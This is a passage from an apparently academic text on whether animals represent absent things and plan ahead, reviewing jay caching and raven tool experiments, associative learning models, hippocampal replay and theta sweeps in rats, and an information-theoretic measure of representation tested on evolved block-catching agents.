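The jays may still have had some appetite for the food they were hiding. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton (2007) addressed this by using specific satiety, an animal's loss of appetite for a food it has just eaten in quantity. In a comparison between groups of scrub-jays, they arranged for birds to be sated on a food when they cached but to want it when they recovered their caches. The jays preferred to hide the food they would lack later, although they had little desire for it at the time. Cheke and Clayton later reported a similar result in Eurasian jays, comparing each bird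 with itself. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* presents this as clear evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, though it adds that squirrel monkeys passed related tests while rats and rhesus macaques appeared to fail.

Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, describe two explanations that do not require jays to foresee anything. One, the mnemonic association hypothesis, applies to the satiety experiments, in which the birds hid and recovered food several times. A jay that found a food it wanted might remember hiding it there, and this success would make it more likely to do the same again. The hypothesis cannot explain the breakfast experiments, in which the jays hid food only once.

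The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that the jays' behaviour could be explained by compensatory caching, a tendency to hide a food in places where it has been scarce. This tendency would spread each kind of food widely and limit what a thief could take. A jay with it would need to have learned which compartment lacked food, but would not need to expect anything about tomorrow.

The two hypotheses account for all the published results only when combined. Two separate mechanisms are not obviously simpler than one, so Morgan's canon is not a clear reason to prefer them to planning.

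Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which planning and compensation predict opposite behaviour. For nine days, Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation, one a day. In the second of two experiments, they found food on alternate days. The predictions for birds that found food on the first day are as follows.

| Compartment | What the jay found on its three visits | What it should expect next | If it plans ahead | If it compensates |
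|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Food, nothing, food | Nothing on day 10 | Hides most here | Hides less here |
| Second | Nothing, food, nothing | Food on day 11 | Hides less here | Hides most here |
| Third | Food, nothing, food | Nothing on day 12 | Hides food here too if it looks three days ahead | Hides less here |

The six jays tested did not consistently cache as either the planning or the compensation hypothesis predicted. One hid nine, eight and eight nuts in the three compartments. A statistical comparison of the possible explanations gave equal caching a probability of 0.72, compensation 0.16 and planning 0.002. An earlier experiment with two kinds of food also supported neither hypothesis.

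The result is strong evidence against planning in this task, and much weaker evidence against compensation. The task was also hard, because to plan, a jay had to work out a three-day cycle of places and a two-day cycle of food from visits of only fifteen minutes, whereas the scrub-jays had faced a fixed arrangement for two hours at a time. Each bird had a single test, and one bird hid only two nuts.

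Canada jays also failed to repeat the scrub-jays' performance in a breakfast experiment. They cached food where it was usually available. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, suggest that the sample of six birds may have been too small. A small sample could easily hide a real preference, but it does less to explain why the birds favoured the wrong place. The species may also differ. Until someone repeats the original experiment with more scrub-jays, the breakfast results are weak evidence for a general claim about jays.

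### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath gave five hand-raised ravens tasks unlike anything ravens do in the wild, to avoid testing caching instincts. The birds learned to open a box of food with a stone of a certain size and to trade a bottle cap, the "token", with a person for food. They also handled other objects that earned them no reward.

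In the main test, the researchers offered a tray with one useful object and three useless ones while the box or the trading partner was out of sight. The raven had to choose an object and keep it for later use. In some trials the tray also held a small piece of food, less attractive than the reward the object could bring. Four ravens took part with each kind of object at first, but only three took part in the later tool tests because one female had invented a way to open the box without the stone.

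| What was on the tray | Delay before use | Stone chosen | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful object and three useless ones | 15 minutes | 50 of 56 times | 143 of 144 times |
| The same | 17 hours | 17 of 18 times | 24 of 24 times |
| The same, with a small piece of food | 15 minutes | 31 of 42 times | 41 of 56 times |
| The same, with a small piece of food | None | 42 of 42 times | 56 of 56 times |

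Ravens choosing at random would have picked the useful object a quarter of the time, or a fifth when the tray also held food. The ravens usually kept and used what they chose. After the 15-minute delay, for instance, they traded about 78 per cent of their tokens. All the birds chose correctly on their first trial of each kind, before they could have learned from the consequences of the test.

Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf (2017) objected that the ravens had already earned food with these objects. A raven might therefore take the stone because the stone had become attractive, without expecting to meet the box again. Osvath and Tomas Persson had similarly conceded in *Great apes can defer exchange* that an ape might select a token because of heavy training and later exchange it out of a separate habit.

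Kabadayi and Osvath argue that a fixed attraction to the useful object should have produced the same choices whether or not the ravens had to wait. When food was also on the tray, the ravens chose the object about three quarters of the time if they had to wait 15 minutes, and every time if they did not. But Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, points out that the test without a delay came last. By then the ravens had earned many more rewards with the objects, so experience might explain the improvement. Repeating the 15-minute test afterwards would have separated the two explanations. If the delay mattered, the ravens should have gone back to taking the food more often.

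### How value passes back along a chain

Picking up a stone is not itself rewarding, so an associative account has to explain how it became attractive. Lind uses conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly precedes a reward becomes rewarding too. A rabbit that has often heard a click before getting food will learn to do things that produce only the click.

Suppose that action B in situation S leads to situation S′. In Lind's model, two learned values then change:

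change in v(S, B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B)]

change in w(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here v is the value of doing B in S, w is the learned value of a situation, u is its inborn value, and α is the speed of learning. For the ravens, seeing the stone leads to picking it up, then to the box, where using the stone leads to food.

Lind sets α at 0.2 and the value of the food at 6. If the learned values start at zero and we ignore the small cost of acting, the first run through the chain raises the box's value to 1.2 but leaves the value of picking up the stone at zero. On the second run, picking up the stone leads to a box that already has some value, so the value of picking it up rises to 0.24. That value reaches 0.62 on the third run and 3.7 on the tenth. After 35 runs, the number of training trials the ravens had with the token, it is 5.98, so nearly all of the food's value has passed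 back to the first step.

The simulated raven chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(v), where v is the option's value, so it usually takes the option with the highest value. If the small piece of food is worth 2 and each of the three useless objects is worth 0, the bird takes the useful object about 80 per cent of the time when that object is worth 3.7 and 97 per cent when it is worth 5.98. The bird can therefore appear to show self-control when it is choosing the most valuable item on the tray.

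Lind simulated 500 birds going through the ravens' training and tests. The simulated birds chose the useful objects well above chance, did somewhat worse when food was on the tray and there was a delay, and were almost perfect in the last test. The model also reproduced the lower success of bonobos and orangutans in a similar experiment, where the apes had less training and no practice with the useless objects. A simpler model without w failed because its birds never learned to value an action that was not immediately followed by food.

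Real ravens took the small piece of food instead of the token in 15 of 56 trials with a delay, while the simulated birds almost never did. The delay may have affected the ravens more because, in the model, waiting does not reduce the value of a reward. Such a reduction would be easy to add, so the mismatch is weak evidence that ravens think about the future. The model also explains the choice of an object better than what the birds did afterwards, because it assumes that a bird can hold on to the object.

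Lind notes that the model meets Osvath and Kabadayi's definition of flexible planning, "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope", in tasks for which the animal has no predisposition. Yet the model cannot imagine alternatives or mentally travel in time. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as planning.

Changing the value of the reward would be a better test. An experimenter could feed a raven the special food until it no longer wanted any, then offer it the tray and end the trial after it had chosen. In Lind's model, the stone keeps its value until the bird has gone through the chain again, so the bird should still take the stone. A raven that remembers which food the stone leads to should take the other food without going through the chain again.

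Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) addressed the reward problem differently in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. Their team included Taylor and Suddendorf, two critics of the raven experiments. The crows saw a baited apparatus, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. They chose the tool that fitted the apparatus they had seen and ignored tools that had been useful with other apparatuses. A general attraction to rewarded objects cannot explain this. A learned link from each apparatus to its tool might, but the crow would still have to remember which apparatus it had seen.

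### A model of caching without an imagined future

Lind left caching out of the simulations. Brea and colleagues built a model of caching and compared its results with 28 published experiments. Clayton, one of the three researchers, had helped to run many of those experiments.

Their simulated jay has a separate hunger for each food and two kinds of learned connection. The first kind stores what the jay has hidden. When it buries a cricket in a tray, a connection forms between the tray's features and a unit for crickets. Overnight the connection moves to a second layer of units, the next night to a third, and so on, with longer stays in the later layers. When the jay sees the tray again, the active unit indicates both the food and its age. If the jay finds that three-day-old crickets are rotten, it becomes less inclined to search any tray that activates the unit for three-day-old crickets.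 This reproduces the real jays' behaviour at the third tray.

The other kind of connection sets how strongly the jay tends to hide a certain food at a certain site. If w is its strength, between 0 and 1, then finding fresh food there changes it by

α × p × (1 − w)

where p is the jay's present inclination to eat that food and α is again the speed of learning. Suppose w is 0.5 and α is 0.4. If the jay is eager for the food when it finds it, with p at 0.9, w rises to 0.68. If it has just eaten its fill, with p at 0.1, w rises only to 0.52. The jay therefore learns to hide food that it will want at recovery, even if it has no appetite for the food when hiding it. Rotten or missing food weakens the connection instead.

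Explaining the breakfast experiments requires one more rule, that a jay's tendency to hide a food at a site grows while it is there and hungry for that food. A jay that gets no breakfast in a compartment will then cache more there in the evening. This is a form of compensatory caching and involves no internal state that represents the next day.

The model reproduced the main statistical results about half the time when it simulated as many birds as the real experiments used, and 85 to 90 per cent of the time when it simulated ten times as many. A rival model that replayed remembered sequences of events before deciding where to hide food did no better. Brea and colleagues conclude that mental time travel is not necessary to explain the experiments.

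The conclusion is justified, but it does not establish that jays work this way. The researchers adjusted the model separately for nearly every experiment, and no single setting captured the large differences between experiments. The two models fit about equally well, so the data hardly favour either. The replay model is also only one way to describe how a jay might use its past to imagine a future.

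### What the rival models still store

The jay and raven experiments could support the conclusion that the bird pictures a future episode, such as itself hungry in a bare compartment the next morning, or only the weaker conclusion that it stores and uses information about something absent. Brea's team and Lind give good reasons to doubt that the experiments establish the first conclusion. The second still holds, at least for the jays, because Brea's model includes their memory of buried food.

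That memory meets most of the conditions philosophers have set for a representation. The connection for crickets in the third tray guides the simulated jay's search when it cannot see any crickets. It belongs to a family of connections for other foods, places and ages, as Haugeland requires. It can also be wrong, as when an experimenter empties the tray. The model compares the expected freshness with the freshness the simulated jay finds, and adjusts the expectation by a fraction of the difference, much as Miłkowski's account of error detection requires. The memory could also hold a realistic number of caches. In *Remembering the "when"*, Brea, Modirshanechi and Gerstner simulated related memory systems with about 20,000 caching events at 1,000 sites.

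The connections that make the simulated jay hide more food in one compartment are, by contrast, closer to an attraction to a place, like the nematode's attraction to the temperature at which it once fed. The same is true of the value that Lind's raven gives to picking up a stone. A value of 6 could have come from meat or from eggs, and it does not identify the food or the box. These states do not stand in for the next day's breakfast, though a defender of representation could call them instructions about what to do.

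On these models, jays need a stand-in to find food they have buried, but not to prepare for a hungry morning. The buried worms, like the leopard behind the bush, have already affected the animal, while tomorrow's hunger has not. Memory of buried food is therefore better evidence of representation than preparation for the future, although preparation is the more striking behaviour.

Haugeland and Gładziejewski need only the weaker conclusion, but Pezzulo requires the animal to produce the state from within. The simulated jay does not, because it recalls the crickets only when it sees the tray. Real jays may be able to think of their caches without seeing a tray, but an experiment that begins by presenting one cannot show this.

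Recent reviews disagree about how much the research has established. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025) write in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* that scientists now widely accept that some birds may have abilities once thought uniquely human. Zentall considers the jay and raven results inconsistent with the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. But the breakfast results do not refute the hypothesis if compensatory caching explains them, nor do the ravens' choices if the stone's history of reward explains them. The satiety experiments test the hypothesis most directly, but the jays in them could have learned from what they found when they recovered their caches.

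Barton and Barrett are more pessimistic. They suspect that the question may be unanswerable, and they complain that the standard of proof keeps changing. This fits disputes in which neither side says exactly what its hypothesis predicts. It applies less well to the work of Brea and colleagues, who used their two models to design an experiment that should tell the models apart with a moderate number of birds. Recordings from jays' brains might also help, since researchers have found neural activity in rats that corresponds to places ahead of the animal.

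## Rats whose hippocampus signals places ahead of them

Mammals need the hippocampus, a part of the brain, to remember places and events. In rats it contains neurons called place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings, the cell's place field. One cell might fire near the door of a room and another in the far corner. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018), in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, explain that place cells also fire in sequences that match past journeys while an animal rests, which researchers call replay.

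In experiments on jays and ravens, researchers can infer what a bird has retained only from its behaviour. With place cells, they can look for activity that corresponds to a distant place before the rat acts, and then see where the rat goes.

### Reading a position from many cells

Researchers first let a rat explore while they record its position and its cells, and work out how often each cell fires at each place. They can then take a fraction of a second of activity and calculate where the rat is most likely to be. If every place is equally likely beforehand and the cells fire independently, the probability of place x is proportional to

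f₁(x)^n₁ × f₂(x)^n₂ × … × exp(−T × [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …])

where f₁(x) is the average firing rate of cell 1 at x, n₁ is the number of times it fired in the period, and T is the length of the period.

Suppose a rat is in a T-shaped maze, and in a tenth of a second cell A fires once, cell B fires twice and cell C does not fire (the numbers are invented).

| Place | Rate of cell A | Rate of cell B | Rate of cell C | Relative weight |
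|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | 10 per second | 1 | 1 | 10 × 1² = 10 |
| Left arm | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 × 10² = 100 |
| Right arm | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 × 1² = 1 |

The rates add up to 12 at every place, so the last factor in the formula is the same everywhere and cancels. The probability of the left arm is 100/111, or about 0.90.

A camera might show that the rat was still in the stem at that moment. The decoder may have made a mistake, perhaps because cell B fired at random. But Johnson (2008), in the doctoral thesis *On the use of cognitive maps*, argues that a brain that remembers or plans should also produce activity that does not match the animal's position. Researchers normally check a decoder by comparing its output with the animal's position, which cannot distinguish these two cases. Johnson proposes checking instead whether the cells fire consistently with one another. If the cells for the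 near end of the left arm fire together, followed by those for the middle and then those for the far end, the activity has an order that random firing would seldom produce, even though the rat is elsewhere.

When researchers say that a rat's hippocampus signals the left arm, they mean that its cells are firing much as they do when the rat is in the left arm.

### Sweeps at a fork

Johnson and A. David Redish published the best-known example in 2007, and Johnson describes it at length in the thesis. They recorded 33 to 72 cells in each of four sessions, using three rats and two mazes. One maze had four T-junctions in a row, and food was on the same side of the last junction all day. The other had a single junction, and a high or low tone indicated on each lap which way led to food. Rats often paused at the last junction, where a wrong turn in the first maze meant a detour of more than three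 metres.

During these pauses, the decoded position moved ahead of the rat down one arm, then down the other. These sweeps lasted 0.15 seconds on average and occurred about 0.6 times a second while the rat was at the junction, taking up about 9 per cent of its time there. They went forwards much more than backwards. They also went down one arm at a time, whereas a general blurring of the signal would have spread into both arms at once.

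The sweeps also changed as the rats learned. In the maze where the food stayed on one side, early sweeps went both ways, then sweeps towards the empty side became rarer, and eventually there were few sweeps in either direction. In the maze with the tones, where the correct side kept changing, sweeps continued in both directions. A rat that considers its options only when it needs to would produce this pattern. But the rats in the first maze also paused less as they learned, and the direction of a sweep was correlated with the direction the rat was moving, so changes in movement might account for some of the changes in the sweeps.

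The hippocampus can signal places ahead of a rat even when the rat doesn't pause. In *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,756 cells from 12 rats in a forked maze. The rats had to choose the correct arm without any outside cue, and they could run at around 50 centimetres a second. While a rat moves, activity in its hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. As rats approached the fork, cells for the left arm sometimes fired on one theta cycle and cells for the right arm on the next, in regular alternation. The researchers found 141 periods in which the arm decoded from the cells' activity switched on at least four successive cycles, and 93 of these were individually unlikely to be due to chance. Activity for the arms tended to come in the second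 half of a cycle.

The decoded arm did not reliably predict which arm the rat then chose. This is compatible with deliberation, since someone comparing two routes has to consider the one they will reject, but it means that Kay and colleagues have not linked the alternation to the decision. They do report that individual cells skipped alternate cycles more often when a choice was coming than when the rat had already made it. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, a review that discusses these recordings, suggests that such activity represents possibilities in general rather than mainly projecting actual experience into the past or future.

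### Sequences that run to a remembered goal

Stronger evidence of a connection with behaviour comes from rats that were standing still. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, put four rats in an arena two metres square with 36 small wells in the floor. The rats alternated between searching for chocolate in an unpredictable well and returning to a "home" well that always held some. A different well served as home each day. For the first 19 trials of a day, the unpredictable well was never the same twice, so each trip home was a new combination of start and goal.

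The researchers recorded from up to 250 cells at once. While the rats were still, the recordings showed 2,028 sequences in which the decoded position travelled across the arena. Each sequence covered between 40 centimetres and two metres in about a tenth of a second, far faster than a rat can run. The sequences resembled replay, and most coincided with ripples, the bursts of fast electrical activity that usually accompany replay.

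When a rat was away from home, its sequences ended more often at the home well than at any other well. They also matched the path the rat was about to take better than the path it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. The rats did not tend to face the direction they were about to go, so the direction they faced does not explain the match. When a rat was about to go somewhere other than home, its sequences matched that path, and the home well featured less in them.

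Other findings partly support this. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* describes an experiment by Singer and colleagues in which rats that had learned a two-choice maze tended to replay the correct path just before choosing. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reports that sequences in the three seconds before an animal sets off depend on where it is going.

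Gillespie and colleagues (2021), however, concluded from their recordings that replay reflected places from the rats' past more than their upcoming choice. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, most replay occurred at the main reward site between trials, and very little occurred at the choice point. It favoured neither the safe arm of the maze nor the arm where the rats received shocks. One rat twice replayed the path up a shock arm just before choosing the safe one, which might have been a warning but was not a plan to go there.

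Memory of past reward could explain part of what Pfeiffer and Foster found. The home well had supplied chocolate on every trial that day, so sequences biased towards rewarded places would tend to end there. Pfeiffer and Foster showed that the time rats spent at the well did not explain the effect, and that the last unpredictable well did not attract sequences in the same way, but that well had supplied chocolate only once. A bias towards past rewards explains less well why the sequences followed the rat's upcoming path when it was not going home. The two conclusions are compatible if replay has several uses and the task determines which one predominates. Even so, sequences that match the future path in one task are poor evidence that replay in general is planning.

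### A rhythm that does not wait for a choice

A different challenge applies to the sweeps that occur while rats run. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded from 16 rats, usually from several hundred cells in each, as the rats looked for crumbs in an open box with nothing resembling a fork in a path. They focused on grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. Each grid cell fires at many locations, which form a regular lattice across the floor.

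In about half of all theta cycles, the decoded position swept out from the rat in a straight line. The average sweep was 22.5 centimetres long and pointed about 24 degrees to the left or right of the direction the rat's head was facing. If one sweep went left, the next usually went right. Among sets of three successive sweeps, 80 per cent alternated perfectly, compared with 61 per cent when the researchers shuffled the directions. Place cells in the hippocampus produced similar sweeps about 20 milliseconds later, so the signal may reach them from the grid cells.

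The sweeps also reached places where the rats had never been. An ordinary decoder cannot identify such places, because nobody has measured how the cells fire there. But grid cells keep the same relations to one another in different surroundings, so Vollan and colleagues could use maps from the open box to interpret their firing on a raised track. The track was 10 centimetres wide, so a rat running down the middle was 5 centimetres from either edge. An average sweep from the open box would end about 9 centimetres to one side (22.5 × sin 24°), past the edge. The sweeps on the track did go into this empty space, on alternate sides, and in the box they went through the walls.

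The alternating sweeps continued in darkness, in an unfamiliar room and in REM sleep. Vollan and colleagues found that a simulated agent alternated in much the same way when its only rule was to aim each sweep where it would overlap least with recent ones. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* describes a possible mechanism, in which cells that have just fired become less ready to fire again. This would favour the other side on the next theta cycle.

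Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, examined what such a rhythm would look like in a forked maze. They simulated a rat whose entorhinal signal swept forward in a straight line, alternately 20 degrees to the left and 20 degrees to the right, regardless of the maze's shape. The simulated place cells fired according to how close this signal came to their fields. A standard decoder then found sweeps that ran up the stem and turned alternately into the left and right arms. This result was inevitable because the decoder could only choose among places on the track, and the places nearest to a point in the empty space on the left were in the left arm.

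Nakano and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from one of Vollan's rats running in an M-shaped maze. The alternation occurred at the fork, but also on the way back, when the rule always required the same turn, and at a corner with only one way to go. Entorhinal cells for each side fired roughly 30 milliseconds before the corresponding place cells. A result from one rat is only suggestive, but it agrees with the regularity that Vollan and colleagues found in all 16 rats.

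If sweeps alternate at every corner and even during sleep, finding them at a fork is little evidence that the rat is weighing its options, because they would have occurred there anyway. A regular scan could still help with a decision, even if the rat does not start it for that purpose. Vollan and colleagues allow that training might align sweeps with paths to a goal. The rhythm also does not obviously explain everything that Johnson and Redish saw, since some of their sweeps lasted much longer than a theta cycle, and the alternation that Vollan's team found was strongest when rats ran fast and straight.

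The sweeps' regularity does not tie them to the rat's present location. In a waking rat, each sweep starts at the rat's location and ends elsewhere. During sleep, even the starting point is no longer tied to where the rat is. Vollan's rats slept in a box 40 centimetres across while the decoded position travelled several metres over tens of seconds, with sweeps branching off to either side. This activity is offline by any ordinary standard. Even if a reflex produced it on a fixed schedule, it would still correspond to places that the rat could not sense at the time.

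It is less clear what a sweep over the edge of a track could be wrong about, since the rat has learned nothing there. The activity may work like a grid reference on a blank part of a map, which picks out a place without recording anything found at it. A sweep into the left arm is also not a mistake about where the rat is, unless another part of the brain uses it as an estimate of the rat's position. Whether a sweep is correct depends on how the brain uses it.

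### Whether anyone has observed a representation

In *Neural Representations Observed*, Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue that philosophers are mistaken to treat representations as theoretical posits. They say neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate neural representations in the laboratory, so representations are as real as neurons. Decoded sweeps and replay seem to be good examples of observed representations, because researchers can follow a sequence across the arena on a screen, a few hundredths of a second at a time.

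One might object that the researchers supply the meaning themselves. Decoding requires only a reliable correlation, which can be useful to an experimenter without being of any use to the animal. For example, a farmer could train a computer to work out which field a cow has been in from the mud on its hooves, but the mud does not represent the field to the cow.

The fact that decoding involves calculation is not a reasonable objection by itself, since astronomers also calculate and still observe planets. The case for representation is also stronger for place cells than for mud, because their activity has relevant features whatever decoder is used. Activity for neighbouring places is similar, so the patterns are related to one another as the places are. The patterns also form a large family, as Haugeland required, and they occur in order when the rat is nowhere near the places concerned.

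But the work by Nakano and colleagues gives reason for caution when inferring what a signal represents from a decoder's output. In their simulation, the signal went straight ahead into empty space while the decoder classified it as a turn into the left arm. A claim to have observed a representation of the left arm would have partly reflected the limited set of outputs available to the decoder.

Haugeland and Gładziejewski both require a representation to guide behaviour, but a match between a recorded sequence and the rat's later path does not show that the sequence guided the rat. The rat's desire for chocolate could both set its legs moving towards the home well and trigger a sequence that ends there, in which case the sequence would predict the journey without influencing it. The evidence from the fruit fly's compass had the same gap, because researchers could move the signal but did not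 see the fly change course.

Interrupting the activity is a more direct test of whether it affects behaviour. Pfeiffer and Foster cite experiments in which researchers applied an electrical pulse whenever they detected a ripple in a waking rat. The pulses impaired working memory, which a rat needs to keep track of what it has recently done, but not its memory for things that stay the same. Something that happens during ripples therefore matters to behaviour. However, the pulses cut short sequences to every place, so they do not show that it matters *which* place a sequence leads to. Navigation also does not always depend on the hippocampus. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a fixed goal even when their hippocampus is not working.

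A sharper experiment would interrupt sequences according to their content. On some trials, the equipment would cut off only sequences heading for the home well, and on others an equal number heading elsewhere. If the rat uses these sequences to find its way, it should get lost more often when the ones leading home are cut off. If both kinds of interruption are equally harmful, the ripples may serve another function.

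### Moving by producing activity for a distant place

Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, took the opposite approach and gave the activity a use. Each rat stood in a harness on a large ball, surrounded by a virtual arena. Running turned the ball, which moved the rat through the arena. The rat first ran to a series of tall, visible markers and received a drink at each. After about 40 minutes, the researchers trained a decoder on the activity of the rat's hippocampal cells. They then disconnected the ball, so that running no longer moved the rat through the arena.

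In the first task, the computer moved the rat to whatever location it decoded, smoothed over three seconds. To get to the next marker, the rat had to produce activity for places it had not yet reached. Three rats managed this, taking an average of 15.1 seconds per marker, compared with 6.9 seconds when running. Decoding and smoothing accounted for a few of the extra seconds. The same decoded paths would have taken much longer to reach markers in shuffled positions, so the rats were not just wandering. They often ran on the ball anyway, but in 10 of 161 trials they reached the marker efficiently while staying still. A fourth rat could not do either task.

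The first task is an imperfect test of whether the hippocampus can signal absent places, because the rat's view changed each time the computer moved it, and the new view could drive the place cells for the new location. The second task rules this out by keeping the rat at the centre of the arena and using its hippocampal activity to move an object instead. The rat received a reward for as long as the object touched the marker. The rats learned to bring the object to the marker and keep it there, then to do the same when the marker moved. Lai and colleagues found 38 periods of at least eight seconds in which a rat hardly moved the ball, and in 34 of them it was guiding the object or holding it in place. The longest period lasted 44 seconds.

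The rats' hippocampal activity had consequences in these tasks, and they adjusted it to get what they wanted. The decoder had been trained only on activity recorded while they ran, so they had to produce patterns that they normally produced by being in a particular place. They did so after only a few sessions, which suggests that they were drawing on an ability they already had. Their success also counts against the idea that the hippocampus merely registers where the rat is. When an object was in the wrong place, the rat could even detect that its activity did not fit its goal, which is close to the error detection that Bickhard asks for.

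Yet a computer turned the activity into movement. In Gładziejewski's car, the steering wheel that used the groove was part of the car, whereas here the experimenters built the equivalent part. The study therefore shows that rats can control activity for distant places when rewarded for it, but not that a rat's brain ordinarily uses such activity to decide where to go. It also does not establish that rats control sweeps or replay. The activity lasted for seconds, and the rats performed as well when the researchers left out the short bursts in which replay tends to occur. Lai and colleagues say that nobody knows whether animals control replay.

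The markers were also in view, and rats generally turned towards them, so looking at a distant marker may have been enough to evoke activity for its location. That activity couldn't just be a response to something straight ahead, because markers in different parts of the arena required different patterns even if the rat faced each one. *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* reports an experiment that avoided this problem by giving rats no specific cue. The rats learned to produce activity for a place the researchers had chosen, and were rewarded for doing so. The activity usually jumped straight to that place, and it changed when the researchers chose another.

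The next step would be to test the rat without the computer. Once a rat has learned to produce activity for a place without a cue, the experimenters could wait until it does so, then switch off the decoder and release the rat. If the rat's own brain uses the activity to guide its movement, the rat should tend to set off for that place. But it might go there only because reward has made the place attractive. To check this, the experimenters should release the rat on other trials when the activity is for somewhere else. A rat that is merely attracted to the place should head there just as often on those trials.

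## Simulated agents and a measure of stored information

Researchers who record from a rat's brain sample a few hundred of its cells and have to guess which features of a room matter to the rat. In a computer simulation, they can record all of an agent's internal states and sensor readings, along with everything around it. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, used this access to define representation as a quantity. Roughly, an agent represents its environment to the extent that its internal states carry information about the environment that its current sensor readings do not.

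### From entropy to R

The definition starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes its possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once we know Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is the average amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X.

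Let E be the state of the environment, S the state of the agent's sensors and M its internal state. The measure is

R = I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M)

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after reading only the agent's sensors, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after also reading its internal state.

Suppose the environment is a fair coin and the agent keeps an internal copy of the side it last saw.

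| Situation | H(E given S) | H(E given S and M) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in view, copy always right | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Coin hidden, copy always right | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Coin hidden, copy right 90 per cent of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| Coin hidden half the time, copy always right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 bits |
| Sensor right 90 per cent of the time, copy always right | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 bits |

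The value 0.47 is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1). While the coin is in view, the copy adds no information to what the sensors supply, so R is zero. Marstaller and colleagues wanted this result because a digital camera also copies what is in front of it, and they did not want to say that cameras have representations.

R treats decoupling as a matter of degree. Philosophers usually ask whether a state can occur without input from its target, whereas R measures how much information the state carries about the target when that input is missing or poor. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, describe it as what a brain knows about its world "with its eyes closed". However, R does not measure the capacity for decoupling, because it stays at zero if nobody ever covers the coin, even for an agent that would have remembered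 the coin perfectly.

The measure also gives a sensible result for the squirrel's hoarding. If the urge to gather is the same whatever winter is coming, it shares no information with the winter, and R is zero. The information is in the inherited rule instead. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows how much information such a rule can contain. If an environment has n states and an agent can take m actions in each, the rule that earns the most reward contains n log₂ m bits about the environment, or 20 bits for ten states and four actions. This result does not show whether the agent has an internal model.

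### Catching blocks

Marstaller and colleagues tested R on agents that evolved to catch falling blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. The world is a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges join. One block falls at a time, moving one square down and one square sideways at each step. The agent, on the bottom row, can move one square left or right or stay where it is. It has two upward-looking sensors on each side of a two-square blind spot.

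No single sensor reading shows which way the block is drifting, and only three of the eight possible readings identify its size. If only the two inner sensors fire, for example, a wide block must be covering the blind spot, but if both left-hand sensors fire, the block could be either size. The agent must therefore keep something from an earlier reading and compare it with the present one. It also has to allow for the drift, because a block overhead with eight steps to go will land eight squares to one side.

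Marstaller and colleagues describe this as predicting where the block will land, but the agent may not need to work that out. It can move as fast as the block drifts, so once it has registered the direction it could keep pace with a small block, much as an outfielder can catch a ball by watching its image. In *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017), some agents in a similar task do seem to follow small blocks and move away from large ones. Success at the task is therefore better evidence of memory than of prediction.

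The researchers evolved two kinds of network, each with four sensor nodes, two motor nodes and ten internal nodes. In the artificial neural networks, a node's new value was a weighted sum of other nodes' values, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. In the "Markov brains", every node was either on or off, and logic gates such as AND and OR determined its next state. A string of numbers served as the genome and specified the connections. In each generation, the researchers tested 100 networks on all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction. Networks that made more correct decisions left more offspring, with random mutations. The researchers ran this process for 10,000 generations and repeated it 200 times for each kind of network.

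R was calculated from four yes-or-no features of the environment: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or right of the agent, whether it was small or large, and which way it was moving. The sensor readings at a given moment determine the first feature, so only the other three can contribute to R at that moment.

Average performance and average R rose together over the generations in both kinds of network, and both measures rose further in the Markov brains. The Markov brains evolved perfect performance in 18 of the 200 runs, while the best neural networks got 77 of the 80 decisions right. Final Markov brains with higher R tended to perform better (a correlation of 0.55), but R and performance were not significantly correlated among the final neural networks (−0.10).

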